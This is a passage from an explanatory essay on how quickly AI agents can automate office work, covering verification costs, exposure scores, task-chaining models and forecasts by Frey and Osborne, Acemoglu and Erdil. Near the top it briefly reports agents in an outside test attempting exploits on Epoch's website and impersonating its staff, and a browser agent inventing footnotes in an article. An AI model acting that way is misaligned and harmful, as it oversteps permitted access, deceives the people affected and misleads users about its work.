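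**Missing authority** means that people haven't given an agent permission to act. OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system. Companies have reason to be careful with permissions. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident in October 2026 in which agents in an outside company's test attempted exploits on Epoch's website and impersonated its staff, though they did not access any private data.

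**Missing skill** is the main obstacle in the freelance projects and in much of Epoch's trial. It is also the only one of the three obstacles that counts as evidence against agents' ability to do the core of a task. As recently as February 2026, a surprisingly large part of the missing skill was using office software. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes Ho's attempt to have an agent publish a finished article on Epoch's website and on the newsletter service Substack, a dull job that takes him about two hours. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text into Substack but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

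### Cheap checks and reversible mistakes

People tend to hand office work to AI agents first when mistakes can be fixed afterward. Ho could fix invented footnotes in a draft, but he could not have recalled ten thousand emails.

Suppose a task takes a person H minutes, checking an agent's attempt takes R minutes, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the check catches every failure and the person then does the task from scratch, the expected time is R + (1 − p)H. Handing the task over saves time when

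R < pH.

For an agent to save time on a three-hour task, checking its work must take less than 83 minutes at OpenAI's 46 percent success rate, and less than 45 minutes at the 25 percent rate for serving code. If the only way to check an answer is to redo the work, checking takes as long as doing the task by hand, and an unreliable agent never saves time. A failure that the check misses does further damage, which may far outweigh the work of doing the task by hand.

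Software does well on both counts. Automated tests run in minutes, and programmers keep old versions of their code, so they can undo a bad change. Quick checking also helps developers train AI models, because the models can practise on problems whose answers a computer can mark. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers can be marked this way.

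Automation of content moderation, the removal of posts that break a platform's rules, also advanced quickly. TikTok said in 2025 that automation found and took down more than 85 percent of the content it removed for breaking its rules. A user whose video is removed by mistake can appeal, and a moderator can restore it. But the figure covers only removals, so it doesn't show how much harmful content the software left up, which is the more serious mistake.

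In customer service, a wrong answer about a delivery date does limited harm, and the customer will often complain. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched an assistant built on OpenAI's models in early 2024. In its first month it handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and Klarna said it was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers could ask for a person, but nobody watched each chat, so unsupervised operation began roughly three years after the core demonstration.

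In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was recruiting people again so customers could always reach a human. Its AI assistant continued to handle about two-thirds of enquiries, and the new staff were for the exceptions. Klarna's early measures, such as the time taken to resolve a chat, were easy to collect but could miss customers who gave up.

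Legal work is slower to automate because mistakes can take years to surface. A badly drafted clause, for example, may matter only once the parties have a dispute. Lawyers also sign what they file and are personally responsible for it. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Checking that a case exists takes minutes, but nobody had done it before filing. But American courts have accepted software for sorting documents for disclosure since 2012, long before language models could write a brief, partly because lawyers can read a random sample and estimate how much the software missed.

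### Will better models close the gaps within months?

Some of these results are only weeks old, and models improve quickly. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from its trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Fable 5.2 averaged about 17 points higher than Fable 5.1 had less than a month earlier, if the two rounds are comparable. The best freelance automation rate rose sixfold in less than a year. In October, OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March.

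Other comparisons are less impressive. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 percent on Epoch's tasks, the same as GPT-6 Astra. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent, compared with 65.7 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra took about half as long but failed only a fifth less often.

AI is also improving, though more slowly, at work that computers can't grade. METR asked models to design new evaluations, a task that calls for research judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the results useful, but they rated newer models "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below". *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method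 as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of how long the skill gap might last. Between March and October, the odds of success (successes per failure) on two-to-four-hour tasks nearly tripled, from 0.30 to 0.85. If the odds kept tripling every seven months, agents would succeed on about 72 percent of these tasks by May 2027 and 88 percent by the end of that year, enough to change how people work. They would reach 99 percent only in about April 2029. This estimate rests on just two data points, and faster AI research could shorten the timeline. But even if agents become useful within months, people could still need to check their work for years.

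Better models also do less to solve the problems of missing context and authority. A more capable model will get more out of the records it has, and people will give a more reliable one wider permissions, but it still won't have access to unrecorded information, such as what two people agreed over lunch.

In February, Ho gave AI an even chance of managing his three test tasks between late 2027 and early 2029. He didn't expect to lose his job then, because he would spend the time saved on whatever AI still did badly. If a model wrote better questions for Epoch's podcast, for example, the hard part would become asking good follow-ups during the recording. He warned that saying "job X is just doing Y" and then predicting when AI can do Y will probably give dates that are too early.

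## Forecasts that score jobs by their tasks

Ho's warning was about forecasts for a single job. Economists apply similar reasoning to hundreds of jobs at once. They list the tasks in each occupation, judge which ones a machine could do, and add up the results. Some of the best-known forecasts are more than ten years old, which is old enough to compare them with what happened.

### Routine work and Polanyi's paradox

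In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published the task model that most later forecasts build on. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) describes it as a grid that separates routine from non-routine tasks and cognitive from manual ones. A task counts as routine if a programmer can write explicit rules for it.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
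| Cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation: computers replace people | Medical diagnosis, legal writing: computers help people |
| Manual | Picking and sorting, repetitive assembly: machines replace people | Truck driving, cleaning: computers change little |

The forecast classed truck driving as hard to automate because nobody could write rules for everything a driver sees and does. Two years later, five driverless vehicles finished DARPA's desert race. The forecast was still a better guide to jobs than that suggests, since the desert had no traffic and the public couldn't buy a driverless taxi ride for another 15 years. It classed picking and sorting as work for machines, which was right for identical parts on an assembly line but much too early for the mixed goods on an Amazon shelf.

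In 2014 Autor named the limit Polanyi's paradox, after Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. People can't state the rules they follow when they recognise a face or judge whether an argument is persuasive, so programmers can't write those rules into software, however cheap computing becomes. Autor described two ways around this. A company can simplify the surroundings until explicit rules are enough, as Kiva did in its warehouses, or engineers can train a machine on examples. He thought the second approach still gave uneven results.

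Systems that learn from examples soon improved, so a task no longer needed written rules to be automated. Forecasters then had to ask how many examples exist and how easily someone can check the answers. Autor's argument still holds where the examples don't record what the skilled person considered, as when a radiologist decides which harmless anomaly to mention to a worried patient.

### Forty-seven percent, or nine

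Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University centred their 2013 forecast on machines that learn. They named three bottlenecks that would make work hard to automate even with such machines: perceiving and handling objects in untidy surroundings, creative intelligence, and social intelligence, such as negotiating or caring for someone.

They then asked machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, and trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine job characteristics that measure the bottlenecks, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The characteristics came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. Frey and Osborne called anything above 70 percent high risk, a group that accounted for 47 percent of American jobs. They expected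 this automation to happen over perhaps a decade or two.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, uses the forecast as an example of assuming that future computers will resemble present ones. He quotes Frey and Osborne's statement that computers depend on a programmer's ability "to write a set of procedures or rules". This is a little unfair, because they went on to argue that machine learning was removing that restriction, and they gave taxi drivers an 89 percent chance of automation. Their bottlenecks to automation are easier to fault. They rated writers and developers of application software at about 4 percent because both jobs need originality. But in a March 2026 Anthropic study of which jobs' tasks people were already giving to its Claude models, computer programmers ranked first.

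The best-known reply to the 47 percent figure came from Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn in 2016. They objected that people with the same job title do different things. For example, Frey and Osborne had rated bookkeeping clerks 98 percent likely to be automated, but only about a quarter of these clerks worked without any teamwork or face-to-face contact. From a survey in which workers described their own tasks, they estimated that about 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk. Gupta and Kumar report that such estimates range from 9 to 14 percent across rich countries.

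The recount is not independent evidence about technology, because Arntz and her colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's ratings and spread them over more detailed descriptions of work. Any mistake in the original labels for those 70 occupations carried over.

In 2021 economists at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, used a similar task-based score to study how employment changed in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Employment grew in every country. Overall, it grew by about 6 percent in high-risk jobs and 18 percent in low-risk ones. The scores were therefore some use for ranking occupations, but it would have been wrong to read "high risk" as a prediction that jobs would disappear. Anthropic describes a similar result for an older forecast that about a quarter of American jobs were vulnerable to moving abroad. Ten years later, employment in most of those jobs had grown healthily.

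### Scoring a sales representative

Most current forecasts use exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work a technology could do. The most widely used come from a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors, most of them at OpenAI. People and GPT-4 rated each O*NET task. It scored 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, 0.5 if that required extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, weight each task by the share of their work that workers say it takes:

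score = sum of (rating × share of work).

Here is a simplified sales representative, with invented ratings and shares.

| Task | Share of work | Rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate prices and terms | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Resolve clients' problems after a sale | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Maintain customer records | 20% | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Write proposals | 30% | 1 | 0.30 |
| **Score** | | | **0.40** |

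A score of 0.40 doesn't mean AI can do 40 percent of the job. Halving the time spent on proposals saves 15 percent of the representative's hours. The saving reaches 25 percent once someone connects the model to the customer database. The firm still needs at least one person for every hour of negotiation, and lower selling costs may lead it to pursue more customers.

The ratings are also unstable. If one rater thinks an agent with access to the client's file could halve the time spent resolving problems, the score rises from 0.40 to 0.50. Mouchel and colleagues found that changing only the randomness setting of the language model doing the rating altered more than a fifth of the labels. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which three newer models applied the 2023 instructions. The highest average exposure among the models was 3.6 times the lowest.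 The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, reports that ratings by different reasoning models correlate at more than 0.8. This can be consistent with the seemingly opposite result above, because a correlation measures whether raters put tasks in a similar order, and two raters can agree on the order while one gives far higher scores. The rankings are therefore more trustworthy than headline totals, such as Eloundou's estimate that 80 percent of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed.

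Even the rankings of jobs differ between older and newer scores. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven sets of predictions and finds that those from 2021 onward agree with each other more than the older ones do. The recent scores generally rise with salary, while some older ones fell with it or showed no relation.

### How to get 0.7 percent

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used exposure scores in 2024 to estimate how much AI would add to American output over ten years. His calculation, as Erdil sets it out, has four steps:

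1. Language models can speed up tasks that account for about 20 percent of wages, by Eloundou's ratings.
2. Only 23 percent of exposed tasks are worth automating at current costs, which leaves 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent.
3. AI cuts the labour cost of those tasks by about 30 percent. Labour is about half of their total cost, so the total falls by 15 percent.
4. The gain is 4.6 percent × 15 percent, or about 0.7 percent over the decade.

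The 23 percent comes from a 2024 study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who asked when automating visual tasks would save money. In one example, a small bakery has five bakers who earn $48,000 each and spend 6 percent of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save about $14,400 a year, much less than a custom vision system would cost. A company that supplied thousands of bakeries could spread the cost across them. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to a general model in which whether AI beats a worker at a task depends on how much of the task there is to do, because someone must pay to train the system however little it is used. Kroger's automated grocery centres had the same problem because they received too few orders.

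Acemoglu applies the figure to language models, which is doubtful because Svanberg's team estimated the cost of vision systems adapted to one task at a time, while a single language model serves millions of customers who write, translate and program with it. If every exposed task were worth automating, his estimate would be 0.20 × 15 percent, or 3 percent. If the exposed share also doubled, it would be 6 percent.

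Erdil accepts the estimate for a technology that amounts to better and cheaper chatbots, but objects that AI in ten years will do many things that today's AI can't do at all. He points to the AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, which doesn't mention answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics. Acemoglu's ten-year forecast runs until 2034, so growth figures can't yet settle the dispute, but his first input has quickly become dated. The 2023 raters had in mind a model that answers prompts, whereas Mouchel and colleagues, in their 2026 instructions, assume an agent that can use a browser and ordinary office software.

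### Testing the scores

Anthropic compared Eloundou's ratings with records of what people do with Claude. Tasks that the raters considered feasible accounted for 97 percent of use, so the ratings are good at ruling tasks out, but they are a poor guide to how much of the feasible work people give to Claude. In computing and mathematical jobs, 94 percent of tasks were rated feasible, while observed use covered 33 percent. Authorising drug refills, for example, had the top rating, but Anthropic had never seen Claude do it. Writing the authorisation takes seconds, but a pharmacist needs it to come from someone entitled to prescribe.

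Claude's customers are not a representative sample of all workers, and *Who Uses AI?* (2026) shows how much that can matter. It compared Claude use by occupation with official projections of job growth and found a large positive relationship in data from December 2024, but slightly negative ones in two later rounds. None of the three differed reliably from zero.

Surveys avoid this problem because they include both people who use any AI product and people who use none. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) compares a corrected exposure score with the AI use that workers reported in 2024 and finds a rank correlation of only 0.28 across 333 occupations.

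Some of the gap comes from differences in local conditions. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, had a language model rate the same tasks separately for 124 countries. In low-income countries, 43 percent of the ratings changed from exposed under American conditions to unexposed under local ones. In 11 of 12 countries, the local ratings were better than fixed industry scores at predicting how advanced firms' technology was. Judging by the model's explanations, machinery and digital records made automation more feasible, while reliance on local knowledge and trusted relationships made it less so. These explanations are the model's judgments and still need to be tested.

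Studies of employment have had mixed results. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records and found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen 16 percent relative to others, while that of experienced workers held steady. They suggest that tacit knowledge may protect older workers, as Schaal notes. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that unemployment since late 2022 has risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young, because people there take longer to find new jobs, though they are not losing jobs any faster.

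By contrast, Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. These results may differ from findings of lower employment partly because graduates who stop looking for work or return to study lower employment without raising unemployment. The pandemic also distorts comparisons, because exposed occupations gained jobs in 2020 and 2021 when office work moved home. In the study that compared scores with reported AI use, an apparent fall in employment in exposed occupations after 2022 disappeared once the researchers excluded those two years.

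Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, used a measure that isn't based on task lists. They took weekly data on the use of AI agents from OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to more than 400 models, and calculated how closely each listed company's share price moved with growth in that use. Companies whose shares rose more when agent use accelerated went on to advertise fewer jobs. A difference of one standard deviation in this measure predicted 2.1 percent lower growth in postings over six months. The figure was 4.7 percent after Anthropic released a much more capable version of its coding agent in September 2025, and there was no such gap before the release. Postings for senior jobs didn't fall significantly. The standard exposure scores for occupations, including Eloundou's, had little power to predict changes in firms' postings.

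Investors may know which companies can reorganise around agents, which can't be learned from a list of tasks. But each company's sensitivity is estimated from at most 26 weeks of share prices, and the method can't identify what the investors had noticed.

### The same four steps in a different order

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) give a reason why adding up separate tasks is misleading. In their model, work is a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or give it to AI and check the result, repeating this until the AI succeeds. They can also give AI several consecutive steps and check only the last one. This saves checking, but a mistake at any step makes the whole attempt fail.

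Their main example has three steps. The names and the unit of minutes below are only there to make it concrete.

| Step | By hand | Checking one AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the data | 25 | 25 | 95% | 25 ÷ 0.95 = 26.3 |
| Analyse it | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 3.5 ÷ 0.3 = 11.7 |
| Draft the report | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4 ÷ 0.9 = 4.4 |

Taken one at a time, the first two steps are quicker by hand and only the report should go to AI. The total is 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three and the analyst checks only the report, the expected time is

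4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes.

AI then does the analysis even though it fails 70 percent of the time and the analyst is better at it. The advantage depends on how quickly someone who sees only the finished report can notice that the analysis behind it is wrong. If that took 10 minutes instead of 4, the advantage would disappear.

The order of a job's steps also affects how much time AI saves, but an exposure score would be the same for either order. Suppose a job has two hard steps, which take 6 minutes each by hand, and two easy ones, which take 8 minutes each. AI succeeds at an easy step 70 percent of the time, and checking an attempt takes 6 minutes, so one easy step takes an average of 8.6 minutes with AI and is faster by hand. If hard and easy steps alternate, the person does everything, in 28 minutes. If the two easy steps come together, AI can do both before a single check,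 which takes an average of 6 ÷ (0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 minutes, and the total falls to 24.2.

Demirer and colleagues looked for these patterns in O*NET tasks and records of Claude use. The steps that AI performs tend to be consecutive. Occupations whose exposed steps are scattered use AI for fewer of them, and AI is more likely to perform similar steps where it also performs the neighbouring ones. The evidence is limited because the order of steps in each occupation was guessed by a language model rather than observed.

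The model also implies that better AI will change a job in jumps. Small improvements do little until a longer run of steps becomes worth handing over to AI, and then the way the whole job is arranged changes. AT&T's exchanges also changed all at once, though mainly because their equipment had to match.

In the 2025 comment in which he doubted that people could divide their own jobs into tasks, Narayanan also argued that radiology is evidence against scoring jobs by their tasks. He knew of no identified task at which radiologists still beat AI, yet their numbers kept growing, so he suggested that jobs may not be bundles of tasks at all. His premise is too strong, since software still struggles with difficult scans that come up in ordinary practice and doesn't advise surgeons or carry out procedures. A defender of the task model can reply that these are tasks too, and that forecasters left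 them off their lists.

But some of the work that connects a job's tasks, such as deciding what to do next or answering for the result, is hard to list as a task itself. Eloundou and her co-authors wrote that if a breakdown into tasks misrepresents how most work gets done, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". Lund and colleagues point out that this caution does not always accompany the scores.

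In his lecture slides, *LAIbor Economics*, Autor (2026) tells students that exposure to automation is "not a sufficient statistic" for what happens to a job. He contrasts ride-hailing, where software removed the expertise but left the driver, with accounting, where it removed supporting tasks and left the expertise. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) likewise does not treat technical exposure as a forecast of lost jobs, because customers may want a person, institutions may require a person to be accountable, or lower prices may raise demand.

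### What the brain can tell a forecaster

These criticisms concern how forecasts infer effects on jobs from abilities. Reasoning from fundamentals has a better record of forecasting the abilities themselves than its reputation suggests.

Erdil compares two ways to forecast what AI will be able to do. Extrapolation projects forward from AI's current abilities and rate of improvement. Reasoning from fundamentals starts with what a task demands: how much computation the brain uses for it, how much data is available for training, and how hard it is to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Erdil grants that extrapolation is often better for tasks AI already does tolerably well. But tasks AI can't do at all have no trend to extend, and he expects most of AI's future economic value to come from them.

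His examples favour forecasting from fundamentals. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their fields had come in the previous 20 years, extended the trend, and estimated that human-level AI was a century or more away. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power, assumed that computers would keep getting cheaper, and predicted human-level AI for 2029. With three years to go, Kurzweil's date looks much closer to being right than Hanson's.

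In Erdil's own version, the brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person reaches 30 after about a billion seconds, so a human education takes about 10²⁴ operations. AI developers passed that amount in about 2023, and on most tasks they also have as much data as a person sees in a lifetime. But they lack a learning method as good as the brain's.

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) points out that storing the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes, while the human genome holds less than one gigabyte. Evolution must therefore have found a compact design for a brain that learns skills, since genes can't contain the skills themselves.

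To estimate when the discovery will happen, Erdil uses physical limits to cap evolution's search at 10⁴⁵ operations. He estimates that people have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations on AI so far, and treats each further tenfold increase as equally likely to produce the discovery. He expects a thousandfold increase by 2030, which is three of the remaining 15 to 19 tenfold steps, or roughly a 20 percent chance. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true probability is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse method with more computing.

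Karpathy used the eyes-and-brain argument to show that driving by camera was possible. Erdil also uses it to estimate what resources should be enough. The weakest part of Erdil's version is the assumption that every tenfold step is equally likely to succeed, which no evidence supports.

Reasoning from fundamentals also leads to predictions about which abilities machines will gain first. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that seeing and moving had evolved over about a billion years, and abstract thought over perhaps 100,000.

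Erdil refines the explanation by arguing that a skill's evolutionary age alone doesn't make it hard to automate, since animals have communicated for a very long time and computers still do it far faster. Evolution must also have had a strong reason to improve the skill. He identifies such skills by how little people differ in them. Nearly everyone walks well, so walking looks easy, whereas the best mathematicians are many times better than the average one. Machines should therefore catch up soonest in the skills where people differ most after equal training.

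In December 2024 Erdil used this to predict that the reasoning parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, digital art and some of the work of senior managers would be automated relatively early, and the work of plumbers, mechanics and surgeons later. Two years on, the prediction of early automation seems right for programming and mathematics. It is less clear for digital art, since the best agents still fall short on most freelance projects. Amazon's trouble with crowded shelves also fits his prediction. He expected law and custom to keep people in management posts even where AI did much of the thinking.

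Schaal turned the theory into an index by having a language model score about 19,000 O*NET tasks on how much people's performance varies, how much tacit knowledge each task needs, how much data exists, and how far the brain's methods surpass AI's. Management, science and engineering came out most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction least.

Schaal presents the index as a measure of how automatable work is in principle, regardless of what AI can do today. It correlates at 0.72 with Eloundou's scores, which he takes as support for the method of rating by AI. The correlation could also mean that the language model's knowledge of current AI influenced its answers to the theoretical questions. Comparing the index with what AI becomes able to do after 2025 would be a better test.

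### Has anyone tested the paradox?

Narayanan says in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox properly. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. He argues that researchers instead remember the tasks that interest them. Thousands of tasks are easy for both people and AI, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and programmers routinely solve them without comment. Others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or hit songs, and few serious researchers work on them. A sample that omits both groups will show the paradox whether or not it is true in general.

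This is a good objection to the paradox as a law of nature, but it matters less for forecasts about jobs. Few people earn a living from tasks that are easy for both people and machines, because machines took over that work long ago. Leaving out tasks that are hard for both is a more serious problem, since companies pay people to pick shares and find hit songs. A fair test would cover only paid tasks and use AI's measured performance on them. Schaal's index covers the right tasks but relies on a model's estimates of their difficulty.

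Narayanan also rejects the evolutionary explanation of Moravec's paradox. Early reasoning programs worked only in closed domains with complete rules, such as chess. Reasoning about law or medicine needs common sense and knowledge of the world, so there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that is easy for computers. He notes that vision was a standard example of a hard problem for machines until deep learning transformed it around 2012. The same could happen in robotics, so he thinks it is a mistake to rely on the paradox to protect manual jobs.

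Narayanan suggests that AI reasons well where it can get quick, accurate feedback on millions of attempts, as in chess, and poorly where it can't, as in legal argument. This explains the progress in programming and mathematics as well as Erdil's theory does, since computers can check answers in both. Management could help show which explanation is right, because people vary widely at it and computers can't grade it. Epoch's trial gives Narayanan some support, because the agents did worst at choosing ideas and spotting the important findings, which can't be graded automatically. His claim that open-ended scientific reasoning remains very much unsolved is harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff give them.

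He advises preparing for technology that already exists instead of trying to predict breakthroughs, because existing technology spreads slowly. Electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories, and Waymo had been testing cars on public roads for more than 15 years before many politicians took notice. The advice suits factories and taxis better than office work, where technology can spread faster. Klarna's assistant was handling two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats little more than a year after ChatGPT came out.
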